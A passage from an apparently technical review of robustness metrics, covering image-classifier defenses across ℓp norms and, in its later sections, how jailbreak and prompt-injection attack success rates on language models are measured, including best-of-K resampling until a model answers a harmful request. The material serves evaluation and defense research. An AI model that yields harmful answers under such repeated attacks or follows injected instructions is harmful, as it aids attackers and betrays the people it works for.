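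Scionis and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing a separate ranking for each norm. The ℓ1-trained model in the earlier table ranks first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th under ℓ∞. Combining these into a single rank would require someone to decide how large an ℓ∞ change is as bad as a given ℓ1 change.

### Budgets that no application faces

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* that the area under a whole curve ignores what the model is for. Their example is a program that reads handwriting to sort mail. If it misreads more than 5% of items, correcting the errors costs more than the program saves, and the post office will not use it. It then makes no practical difference whether a strong attack would reduce the program's accuracy to 60% or 40%, but the area is larger at 60%.

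An earlier measure, the *accuracy-robustness area*, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, so that a defense gets no credit for guessing. McCoppin and colleagues consider this too lenient, since a model can beat guessing and still be useless. Their alternative, *expected viable performance* (EVP), lets the task set the range. The user chooses a minimum acceptable accuracy τ, and the area stops at the budget *D*_τ where the model's accuracy first drops below it:

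$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

With a threshold of 50%, defense P scores 4.5 and Q scores 3, the same as their full areas. With a threshold of 60%, P's range ends at budget 1, where its accuracy drops to 50%, so its score falls to 1 while Q's remains 3.

McCoppin and colleagues found the same dependence in trained models. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three versions adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes of different sizes. The ordinary classifier had the highest EVP for thresholds above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, the model trained with a budget of 0.25 had the highest EVP, and at lower thresholds the best models were those trained with successively larger budgets. Models trained against large changes lose some accuracy at small budgets, and a strict threshold excludes the gains at large budgets that would otherwise offset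 this loss.

This works only if the threshold comes from the application. For users without one, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default based on the number of classes, with 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. With that default, a thousand-class model that is wrong 98% of the time would still count as viable. The sharp cutoff is another weakness. Defense P loses more than three quarters of its score when the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. McCoppin and colleagues plan to study softer thresholds.

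A minimum accuracy also doesn't show which budgets will occur. The general formula behind EVP weights each budget by its probability, which an operator could supply after measuring a camera's noise. An attacker able to make changes of up to 8/255 has no reason to stop at 2/255 if the larger change works better and has no added drawback, so the relevant figure is then the accuracy at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose, because two defenses with equal areas can differ at every budget they care about.

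## Defenses that lead on one summary and trail on another

The ranking of defenses can also change when every budget stays fixed and only the summary changes. This usually happens when a defense holds up well against some attacks in the pool and collapses against others, as defense A does in the running example. Better training can reduce the difference, but no classifier can do well against both attackers in the two-class task that Tramèr and Boneh analyzed.

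### Two attackers that no classifier can withstand

The task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label *y* with probability *p*₀, and *d* weak features, which are random numbers whose mean leans very slightly towards the label:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

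Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, α is 2 and *p*₀ is 95%. Then η is 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

The ℓ∞ attacker's budget of 2η, or 0.04, is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes them all point to the wrong label, but it barely affects the strong feature. The ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2 and can use all of it to change the strong feature from 1 to −1. The same budget spread over the weak features would shift their sum by only 2.

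| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Uses only the sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% | 2.3% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The averages differ by at most 2.5 points, while union accuracy ranges from 0% to 50%. According to the theorem, no classifier averages above 50% here, no matter how it combines the features.

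The proof compares two attacked inputs. Take an input with label +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker change it. Its strong feature still looks like that of a +1 input, but its weak features look like those of a −1 input. Now take an input with label −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip its strong feature. The result has exactly the same statistics, although the correct answer is the opposite one. Let *q* be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to this mixture, and *q*′ the probability that it answers +1 to the reverse mixture. Then

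$$\mathrm{acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(1+q-q'),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_1=\tfrac12(1+q'-q)$$

and the two accuracies add up to exactly 1. Whatever the classifier gains against one attacker it loses against the other. These attackers follow a fixed recipe, and a better search within the same budgets can only lower the sum.

Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair *mutually exclusive perturbations*. They prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. If the features lie on a grid, a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to one of *N* positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels) and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores those positions depends on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√*N*.

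The trade-off seems less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh note that their task is much simpler than real data and does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable. Their best joint model on CIFAR-10 had 65.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks, which add up to well over 100%. They suspect that networks rely on superficial statistics of the data that share some properties with the weak features in their task.

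*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric account of why attacks differ. The easiest way across the boundary between two classes depends on the kind of change allowed if the boundary bends sharply, but all attacks push in similar directions if it is nearly flat. The paper reports that in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes spread over almost all of about 3,000 possible directions. In a network trained against ℓ∞ changes, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes were mostly confined to the same 250 directions.

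Shared directions are not enough to protect a model, though. Four methods that train only against ℓ∞ changes reached union accuracies of 15% to 20% over the three norms. Patil and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and adjusted during training how much each pixel received. This raised union accuracy by 14 to 20 points and training time by about 10%, so much of the unevenness across norms was avoidable.

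### Specialists on real pictures

Tramèr and Boneh trained three MNIST models, one each against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, and tested each on 1,000 images. They ran two or three attacks for each norm, some using gradients and others using only the label the model returns. An image counted as misclassified under a norm if any of that norm's attacks fooled the model. Accuracies are in percent.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Union |
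|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 38.2 | **6.8** |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | **46.7** | 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ specialist has the lowest average accuracy but the highest union accuracy. The ℓ2 specialist has the highest average, but it classifies only four of the 1,000 pictures correctly under every attack, compared with 68 for the ℓ∞ specialist. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a defense performs against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. A union accuracy of 6.8% is still far from secure, so the change in rank doesn't show that ℓ∞ training solves the problem.

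The ranking by average also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Training against ℓ1 changes gives some protection against ℓ2 changes and vice versa, so two of the three columns measure much the same ability. If ℓ1 and ℓ2 shared half the weight and ℓ∞ had the other half, the ℓ∞ specialist would lead on both summaries, with an average of 51.4%, compared with 32.3% for the ℓ1 specialist and 35.2% for the ℓ2 specialist.

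Pools of two attacks give similar reversals on a smaller scale. For ℓ∞ changes and rotations on CIFAR-10, the rotation specialist has a higher average than the ℓ∞ specialist (41.3% to 40.0%) but a lower union accuracy (0.0% to 8.7%). On MNIST, the averages are 47.3% and 45.8%, but both specialists' union accuracies are nearly zero.

Sometimes two defenses rank in the same order on both summaries, but the gap between them differs. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh report an average accuracy of 44.9% and a union accuracy of 16.4% for the ℓ∞ specialist. (Its accuracies of 71.0% on ℓ∞ and 16.4% on ℓ1 average 43.7%.) The ℓ1 specialist scores 60.0% and 53.1%, so it leads by about 15 points on average accuracy and almost 37 on union accuracy. Its training carried over to ℓ∞ changes, with 53.4% accuracy, far better than ℓ∞ training carried over to ℓ1 changes.

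Published defenses show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the 2023 leaderboard of Dai and colleagues, none of the top three defenses by average robustness is in the top three by robustness to the worst attack.

### How gradient masking changes the ranking

The results in the MNIST table would be very different without the attacks that use only the model's predicted label, because the ℓ∞ specialist's pixel filters mask the gradients that other ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks need. The next table recalculates the averages using one gradient-based attack per norm. It includes two models trained on all three norms, one on the mean of the three losses and one on the largest.

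| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average, gradient attacks only | Average, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 66.9 | 78.1 | **78.7** | 38.2 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 53.0 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| All three, mean loss | 76.7 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 63.0 |
| All three, largest loss | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.7 | 73.2 | **63.4** |

The gradient attacks alone would rank the ℓ∞ specialist first of the five, ahead of both models trained on all the attack types, but adding the other attacks puts it last. Results for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 specialists hardly change, because their robustness to the attacks they trained on appears to be real. For example, the ℓ2 specialist has 81.7% accuracy under the label-only Boundary Attack, compared with 74.7% under the gradient attack.

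Masking is also a problem during training. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the changes its attack finds, and a model can do this by resisting harmful changes or by making them hard to find. Tramèr and Boneh found that masking gave the ℓ∞ specialist a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the models trained on those attacks had. The two jointly trained models learned the same filters. The one trained on the largest loss kept 75.7% accuracy under the gradient-based ℓ2 attack but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

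This goes against an earlier belief that training with a strong gradient attack prevents gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest either training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending provable defenses to several kinds of change.

Masking can affect CIFAR-10 models as well. Maini and colleagues trained an ℓ1 specialist that did reasonably well against the gradient attack it had trained on, but its accuracy under all ℓ1 attacks together was 7.9%. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 specialist reached 66.2%. They used a smaller budget, about 7.8 instead of 12, but they also randomly varied how many pixels their training attack altered per step. When they kept that number constant, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general.

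### Training on the mean, on the worst attack, or step by step

Each summary can be turned into a training method. *Average training*, which corresponds to average accuracy, attacks every training picture once per threat model and minimizes the mean of the losses. *Worst-attack training*, which corresponds to union accuracy, runs the same attacks but learns only from the one that produces the largest loss on each picture.

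Danskin's theorem supports training on only the worst change to an input, because the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that change. The theorem assumes that the attacker has found the true worst change. If the ℓ1 search is weak or the model masks its gradients, the measured ℓ1 loss is too small, so worst-attack training picks another attack and the model never trains on the ℓ1 changes that would harm it most.

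Maini and colleagues point to another limitation. Each search stays within its own threat model from start to finish and makes no use of what the others find. Their alternative, *multi steepest descent* (MSD), combines the threat models within a single search. From the current change δ⁽ᵗ⁾, it works as follows:

1. For each norm *p*, take the step *v*ₚ that most increases the loss for a given step size in that norm.
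2. Bring the result back within that norm's budget, which gives one candidate change per norm.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest loss and start the next step from there.

In symbols, with *P*ₚ for the operation that brings a change back within budget,

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},\,y\big)$$

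The search might take several ℓ∞ steps, switch to ℓ1 when that does more damage, and then switch back. The final change lies within at least one of the budgets because the last operation brings it inside one. Training then uses this single change, as ordinary adversarial training does.

The table shows results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The averages come from the three norm columns.

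| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3 | **50.7** | 57.3 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 | **90.2** | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All three, mean loss | 84.6 | 42.5 | **65.0** | **54.0** | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| All three, largest loss | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 34.9 |
| All three, MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | **55.1** | **47.0** |

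The ℓ∞ specialist would rank first on a leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks alone, but it is fifth of six on union accuracy. The MSD model doesn't lead under any single norm, and average training beats it under both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Their averages differ by only 1.3 points, but MSD is 6.4 points ahead on union accuracy. That gap is 64 images, too many to attribute to the choice of test images, however the two models' failures overlap.

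On CIFAR-10, worst-attack training scored 5.7 points lower than average training on union accuracy, even though that is the objective it trains for. On MNIST it scored higher, at 42.1% against 34.9%. *RAMP* (2024), a paper on training against several norms, describes average training as generally good for accuracy on unaltered pictures but not for union accuracy, because it does not penalize the worst case. The CIFAR-10 table supports the point about unaltered pictures, but the quality of the search apparently mattered more for union accuracy than the choice of objective.

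Maini and colleagues also found the two simpler methods hard to tune. In a quick test on MNIST with three gradient attacks and one label-only attack, only 10% of the settings they tried for worst-attack training gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. With the gradient attacks alone, nearly all the models exceeded 50%, so masking again accounts for much of the difference. Models with more threshold filters in their first layer were more vulnerable to the label-only attack, and the MSD model had fewer of these filters.

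On MNIST, the earlier defense B-ABS also has a slightly higher average accuracy than MSD (66.0% to 65.2%), although its union accuracy is at least 19 points lower. A related version, ABS, has about the same average as worst-attack training (55.3% to 55.2%), but its union accuracy is at most 8%, compared with 42.1%. The averages for B-ABS and ABS are probably too high because the original tests used a smaller ℓ2 budget.

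Some of MSD's advantage comes from extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), Croce and Hein estimate that training on the worst attack or on the average over three norms takes nearly three times as much computation as training against one norm, and that MSD takes about twice as much. Those estimates assume the same number of attack steps. MSD's published CIFAR-10 result used 50 steps per picture, and Patil and colleagues measured its training time at about ten times that of fast single-attack methods. They report that with only five steps, MSD takes as long as ordinary adversarial training and is no more accurate.

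MSD is still a common baseline. In 2026, Zhang and Wang measured its union accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 35.84%, about four points below their own method.

### Whether 1,000 pictures can separate two training methods

Tramèr and Boneh compared average and worst-attack training on four pools, using 1,000 test pictures each time.

| Data and attacks | Average training: average | Average training: union | Worst-attack training: average | Worst-attack training: union |
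|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 63.0 | 49.9 | **63.4** | **52.4** |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 87.3 | 82.9 | **87.6** | **83.8** |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 62.5 | 59.4 | **64.1** | **61.1** |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | **73.0** | 65.2 | 72.4 | **65.7** |

In the last row, each method leads on the summary it trains for, but the lead on union accuracy is 0.5 points, or five pictures. That is too small for the test to separate the two methods on union accuracy, whichever pictures they failed on. Only pictures on which the two models differ can tell them apart. The best case for worst-attack training would be that its model survived on all 652 pictures where the other did, plus five more. Even then, if the methods were equally good, all five differing pictures would favor the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20. Any other pattern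 with the same totals would be weaker evidence.

Average training's 0.6-point lead is a difference of about 12 marks out of 2,000. If the models disagreed on just 5% of the marks, and those disagreements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.5 points, so a 0.6-point lead could easily arise by chance.

A larger test would help, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test pictures. If the models disagreed on 10% of pictures, it would take around 15,000 to have about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points. Training also adds noise. Wang and colleagues repeated each of their CIFAR-10 training runs five times and found standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.40 points in average robust accuracy.

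Worst-attack training leads on union accuracy in all four rows, which is some evidence in its favor. Its lead was larger in the four-attack experiment from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, at almost seven points.

### What a small gap means

For two attacks, the share of pictures that survive only one is twice the gap between average and union accuracy, as in the earlier example. With *k* attacks, an input that survives some but not all adds between 1/*k* and (*k* − 1)/*k* of an input to the average and nothing to the union. If *m* is the share of these mixed inputs, then

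$$\frac{k}{k-1}\,(\bar A-U)\;\le\; m\;\le\; k\,(\bar A-U)$$

The CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ changes and rotations have gaps of 7.8 and 6.7 points between average and worst-case accuracy, so they classify 15.6% and 13.4% of the images correctly under one attack but not the other. The MNIST model trained on the worst attack from three norms has a gap of 11.0 points, so it classifies between 16.5% and 33% of the images correctly under some attacks but not all.

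A small gap therefore means that mostly the same inputs fail under every attack, whether those inputs are few or many. An undefended CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 0.0% accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, so its gap is zero.

The gap also limits when the two summaries can rank defenses differently. If a defense leads another on average by more than its own gap, it must also lead on union, because the other defense's union accuracy can't exceed its average. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, the worst-attack model leads the ℓ1 specialist by 4.1 points on average and has a gap of 3.0, so it must also lead on union. On MNIST, the ℓ2 specialist leads the ℓ∞ specialist by 8.5 points on average, but its gap is 46.3, so it could still trail on union.

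### Ten leaderboard models under several norms

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes. Their leaderboard accuracies range from 43.21% to 71.07%, with a mean of 63.6%. Their mean accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms and 23.5 points lower when only the worst norm was counted. The models were weakest against ℓ1 changes.

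The 23.5-point figure in the abstract is the drop from the ℓ∞ score to the score on the worst norm. The abstract describes it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points. "Worst case" means the lowest score on any single norm, not the worst norm for each picture, so the mean of about 40% that remains is only an upper bound on mean union accuracy.

Even that ceiling may be too high, because Talluri used a single ℓ1 attack and lists ℓ1 budgets of only 1, 3, 5 and 10. Maini and colleagues used a budget of 12 when their ℓ∞ specialist fell to 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks. The newer models are also larger and better trained, so the smaller budgets may not explain the whole difference.

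The results show that an ℓ∞ score overstates robustness to other changes, but they are only weak evidence that the ranking would change. The drop from the ℓ∞ score to the score on the worst norm had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across the ten models. A drop this uniform keeps most of the models in the same order, although it could easily swap the top two, which are 0.38 points apart.

### How training on one attack affects the others

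Wang and colleagues measured interference between attacks. They started with a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes, trained it on one attack for three more passes through the data, and recorded how its accuracy changed under every attack in the comparison. They then moved on to the next attack. Each row of the resulting matrix gives the effects of training on one attack.

The entries add up to −0.355, or a total loss of 35.5 percentage points. The detailed matrix covers 11 of the 21 attacks that the CAS method trains on. Spread over its 121 entries, the total would be a loss of about 0.3 points each. The net effect is small because large gains and losses mostly cancel. Training on Gabor noise helped against many other attacks, while training on JPEG distortions and wood-grain patterns did widespread harm. Training on ℓ∞ changes improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, but training on ℓ2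 changes reduced accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

Because the model was trained on the attacks one after another, a negative entry in the matrix may mean that two attacks need conflicting features, or that the model was forgetting what it had learned several attacks earlier. Training on pixelation even lowered accuracy against pixelation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that three passes may have been too few. Using a different order, or a fresh copy of the starting model for each attack, could give different entries.

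The study reports no worst-case accuracy, either per image or per attack. Its main results are weighted averages that give the three ℓp attacks half the weight and split the rest among the other 18. On CIFAR-10, average training scored 51.46%, and training on one randomly chosen attack per step scored 51.41% with about a twentieth of the computation. CAS scored 51.79%, and PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients before combining them, scored 52.07%. With equal weights on all 21 attacks, CAS would lead PCGrad by 50.99% to 50.85%. Both gaps between CAS and PCGrad are smaller than the 0.35-point standard deviation between CAS runs. These averages don't show whether the methods also have similar union accuracies, which could differ by many points, as they did for average training and MSD.

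## One attempt or the best of many: attack success rates for language models

An evaluator usually learns little from repeating an attack on an image classifier. Language models, however, normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request the first time may answer it the tenth. Each repeat adds a column to the results table, where the rows are now requests or tasks, so one attack can fill hundreds of columns.

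The term "attack success rate" covers several summaries. The *single-attempt success rate* is the chance that one attempt works, averaged over the requests. The *best-of-K success rate* is the share of requests on which at least one of *K* attempts works. It corresponds to one minus union accuracy, with attempts in place of attacks. A mean over attack methods can mix the two rates. For example, Nguyen and colleagues averaged over eight jailbreaks, some of which use one response per request, while another uses up to 25.

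### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate usually counts the goals an attacker reaches, not the attacks that work. They treat the rate as an estimate of an *attack success probability*, the probability that the attacker reaches a goal drawn at random from some population. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the population contains, what the attacker can do, and how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same goal.

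Two measured attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable probabilities and do so accurately. Otherwise the comparison is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. An appendix by Chouldechova and colleagues lists the probabilities that different papers estimate. The table gives the main ones, with their counterparts for image classifiers.

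| Name | Probability | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | A single response to a random request is a success | Error rate under one attack |
| Top 1 of *K* | At least one of *K* responses to the same prompt is a success | Union error over *K* repeats |
| Top 1 of a set of attacks | At least one of the attacks works on the request | Union error over different attacks |
| Best 1 | The attack that does best over all requests works on a random one | Error rate under the worst single attack |

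These names are not standard. One widely cited jailbreak study uses "Top-1" for success under any of several attacks, and another uses it for the success rate of the single best attack.

"Best 1" also depends on whether the evaluator chooses the best attack using the same requests that score it. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries all of them on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 61% on average, by luck. Testing the winner on new requests would remove this bias. The same effect makes measured worst-single-attack accuracy slightly too low on a small test set.

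### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K)=1-(1-p)^K$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The formula holds for one request. If request *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, the best-of-*K* success rate is the average

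$$S_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]$$

The single-attempt rate doesn't determine this average. Suppose systems X and Y both fail on 2% of single attempts. Every request to X carries a 2% risk, while Y always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest. The table adds system Z, which has a 4% risk on half the requests and none on the others.

| System | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
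|---|---|---|---|
| X: 2% risk on every request | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| Z: 4% risk on half the requests | 2% | 16.8% | 49.2% |
| Y: certain failure on 2% of requests | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If a thousand people each send a random request once, each of the three systems will give about 20 harmful answers. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request and can ask 100 times will usually get it from X and almost never from Y.

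For a given average single-attempt success rate, the best-of-*K* rate is highest when every request has the same success probability *p*, because each further increase in *p* adds less to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Substituting the average for *p* therefore gives an upper limit if the attempts are independent, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed it.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the success probability as unknown and models it with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters *a* and *b*, the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and

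$$S_K=1-\prod_{j=0}^{K-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 9.8, the mean is again 2%, but most requests have a risk close to zero and a few have a much higher one. The success rate after 100 attempts is then about 39%. An evaluator can fit *a* and *b* to a few attempts per request and extrapolate to more attempts. This extrapolation is weak because a few attempts can't distinguish a risk of zero from one of 0.5%, and that difference matters a great deal by the hundredth attempt.

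Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of attempts, which gives the counterpart of an accuracy-budget curve. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that a single rate counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison had set a best-of-*K* rate against a single-attempt rate. In it, Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an earlier one, GCG. They generated one response per request with GCG and 392 with their own method, eight under each of 49 settings of the model's word-sampling procedure. A scoring model then picked one of the 392 for the judge to evaluate.

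If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is more effective. GCG's search goes through 500 candidate prompts per request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would use 392 of them and count a success if any worked.

To find out how much of the improvement came from counting the best response, they generated 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings and two additional settings with more randomness. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with randomness.

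More randomness lowered the success probability for many requests but moved others from practically zero to slightly above it. Suppose one request drops from 60% to 55% while another rises from 0% to 5%. Their mean stays at 30%, but the best-of-49 rate for the pair rises from 50% to 96%. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with randomness, so the settings had some effect of their own there.)

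An attack scored on its best attempt should have to beat the unaltered request repeated just as often. One large study gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request each but allowed its baseline, the unaltered request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 responses per request and very random sampling, and its success rate reached 0.83. The original study's best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model, and most were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Of the ten about politics, only one asked for something that would clearly break the OpenAI policy the category was based on.

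Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one. With at most five responses each, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and Rewriting on 16%. Rewriting was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, the formula would give DeepInception a success rate of 85.5% with five responses. Its actual rate of 66% is lower, as expected if some requests were harder than others.

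### How judging errors build up

A wrong label is easy to check, but deciding whether a response gives real help with a harmful request takes judgement, and evaluators usually leave that decision to another model. If that model wrongly decides that a response gives such help, the evaluation counts a failed attack as a success. Measured robustness is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on true robustness.

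If the judge wrongly marks a harmless response as a success with probability *f*, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate and 50 attempts, which gives a 39.5% chance. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on about two fifths of the requests, compared with 1% in a single-attempt test.

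A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, but the successes it misses affect a best-of-*K* rate much less than a single-attempt rate. If a request has a 20% chance of success per attempt and the judge recognizes only half the successes, a single attempt registers as a success 10% of the time. Over 50 attempts, the judge recognizes at least one success 99.5% of the time.

False alarms build up this way only if they are spread across the requests, like the failures of system X. If the judge always misreads responses to the same 1% of requests and makes no other mistakes, the false-alarm rate stays at 1% after any number of attempts. An error rate measured on individual responses is therefore not enough to determine how wrong a best-of-*K* figure is. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the judge on the complete procedure, including the step that selects a response from many.

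They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, a language-model judge found successes on 50% of the requests and a trained classifier on 80%. A rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 100%. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The choice of judge made a large difference, but an informal reading by hand gave about 42%, so judging errors probably don't account for most of the language-model judge's 50%.

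The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

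### What a clean result proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no successful attacks shows about rare failures. If the true rate of harmful responses is *p*, the probability that *n* independent prompts produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the true rate is therefore below that level with 95% confidence.

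That limit applies to single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.57% chance of success on every request, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on about 44% of requests. A single-attempt test of this size with no successes therefore can't rule out a best-of-100 rate of 44%.

Rarer failures require much larger tests to detect. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one failure, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts finds no failures 59.4% of the time.

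Kaur argues that benchmarks are still useful for common failures. For deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one failure. At a rate of 1%, the evaluator should expect about five failures, so seeing only one also favors the lower rate. For rates below about 0.13%, one failure provides more evidence than a clean result.

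Only independent trials count in this calculation. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. Prompts from the same template tend to fail together, which also reduces the effective number of trials. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts give roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

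The success rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. For Claude 2, an early model, the developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases of a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, a best-of-five rate. If one such response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.24% to 1.2%, and Kaur notes that the exact share can't be determined from the published figures.

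A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if it would have failed against an unsafe model too. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to try each attack procedure on a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both, evaluators can't use it to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones.

### Success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts

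Some developers now report attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Most of these figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task for someone else.

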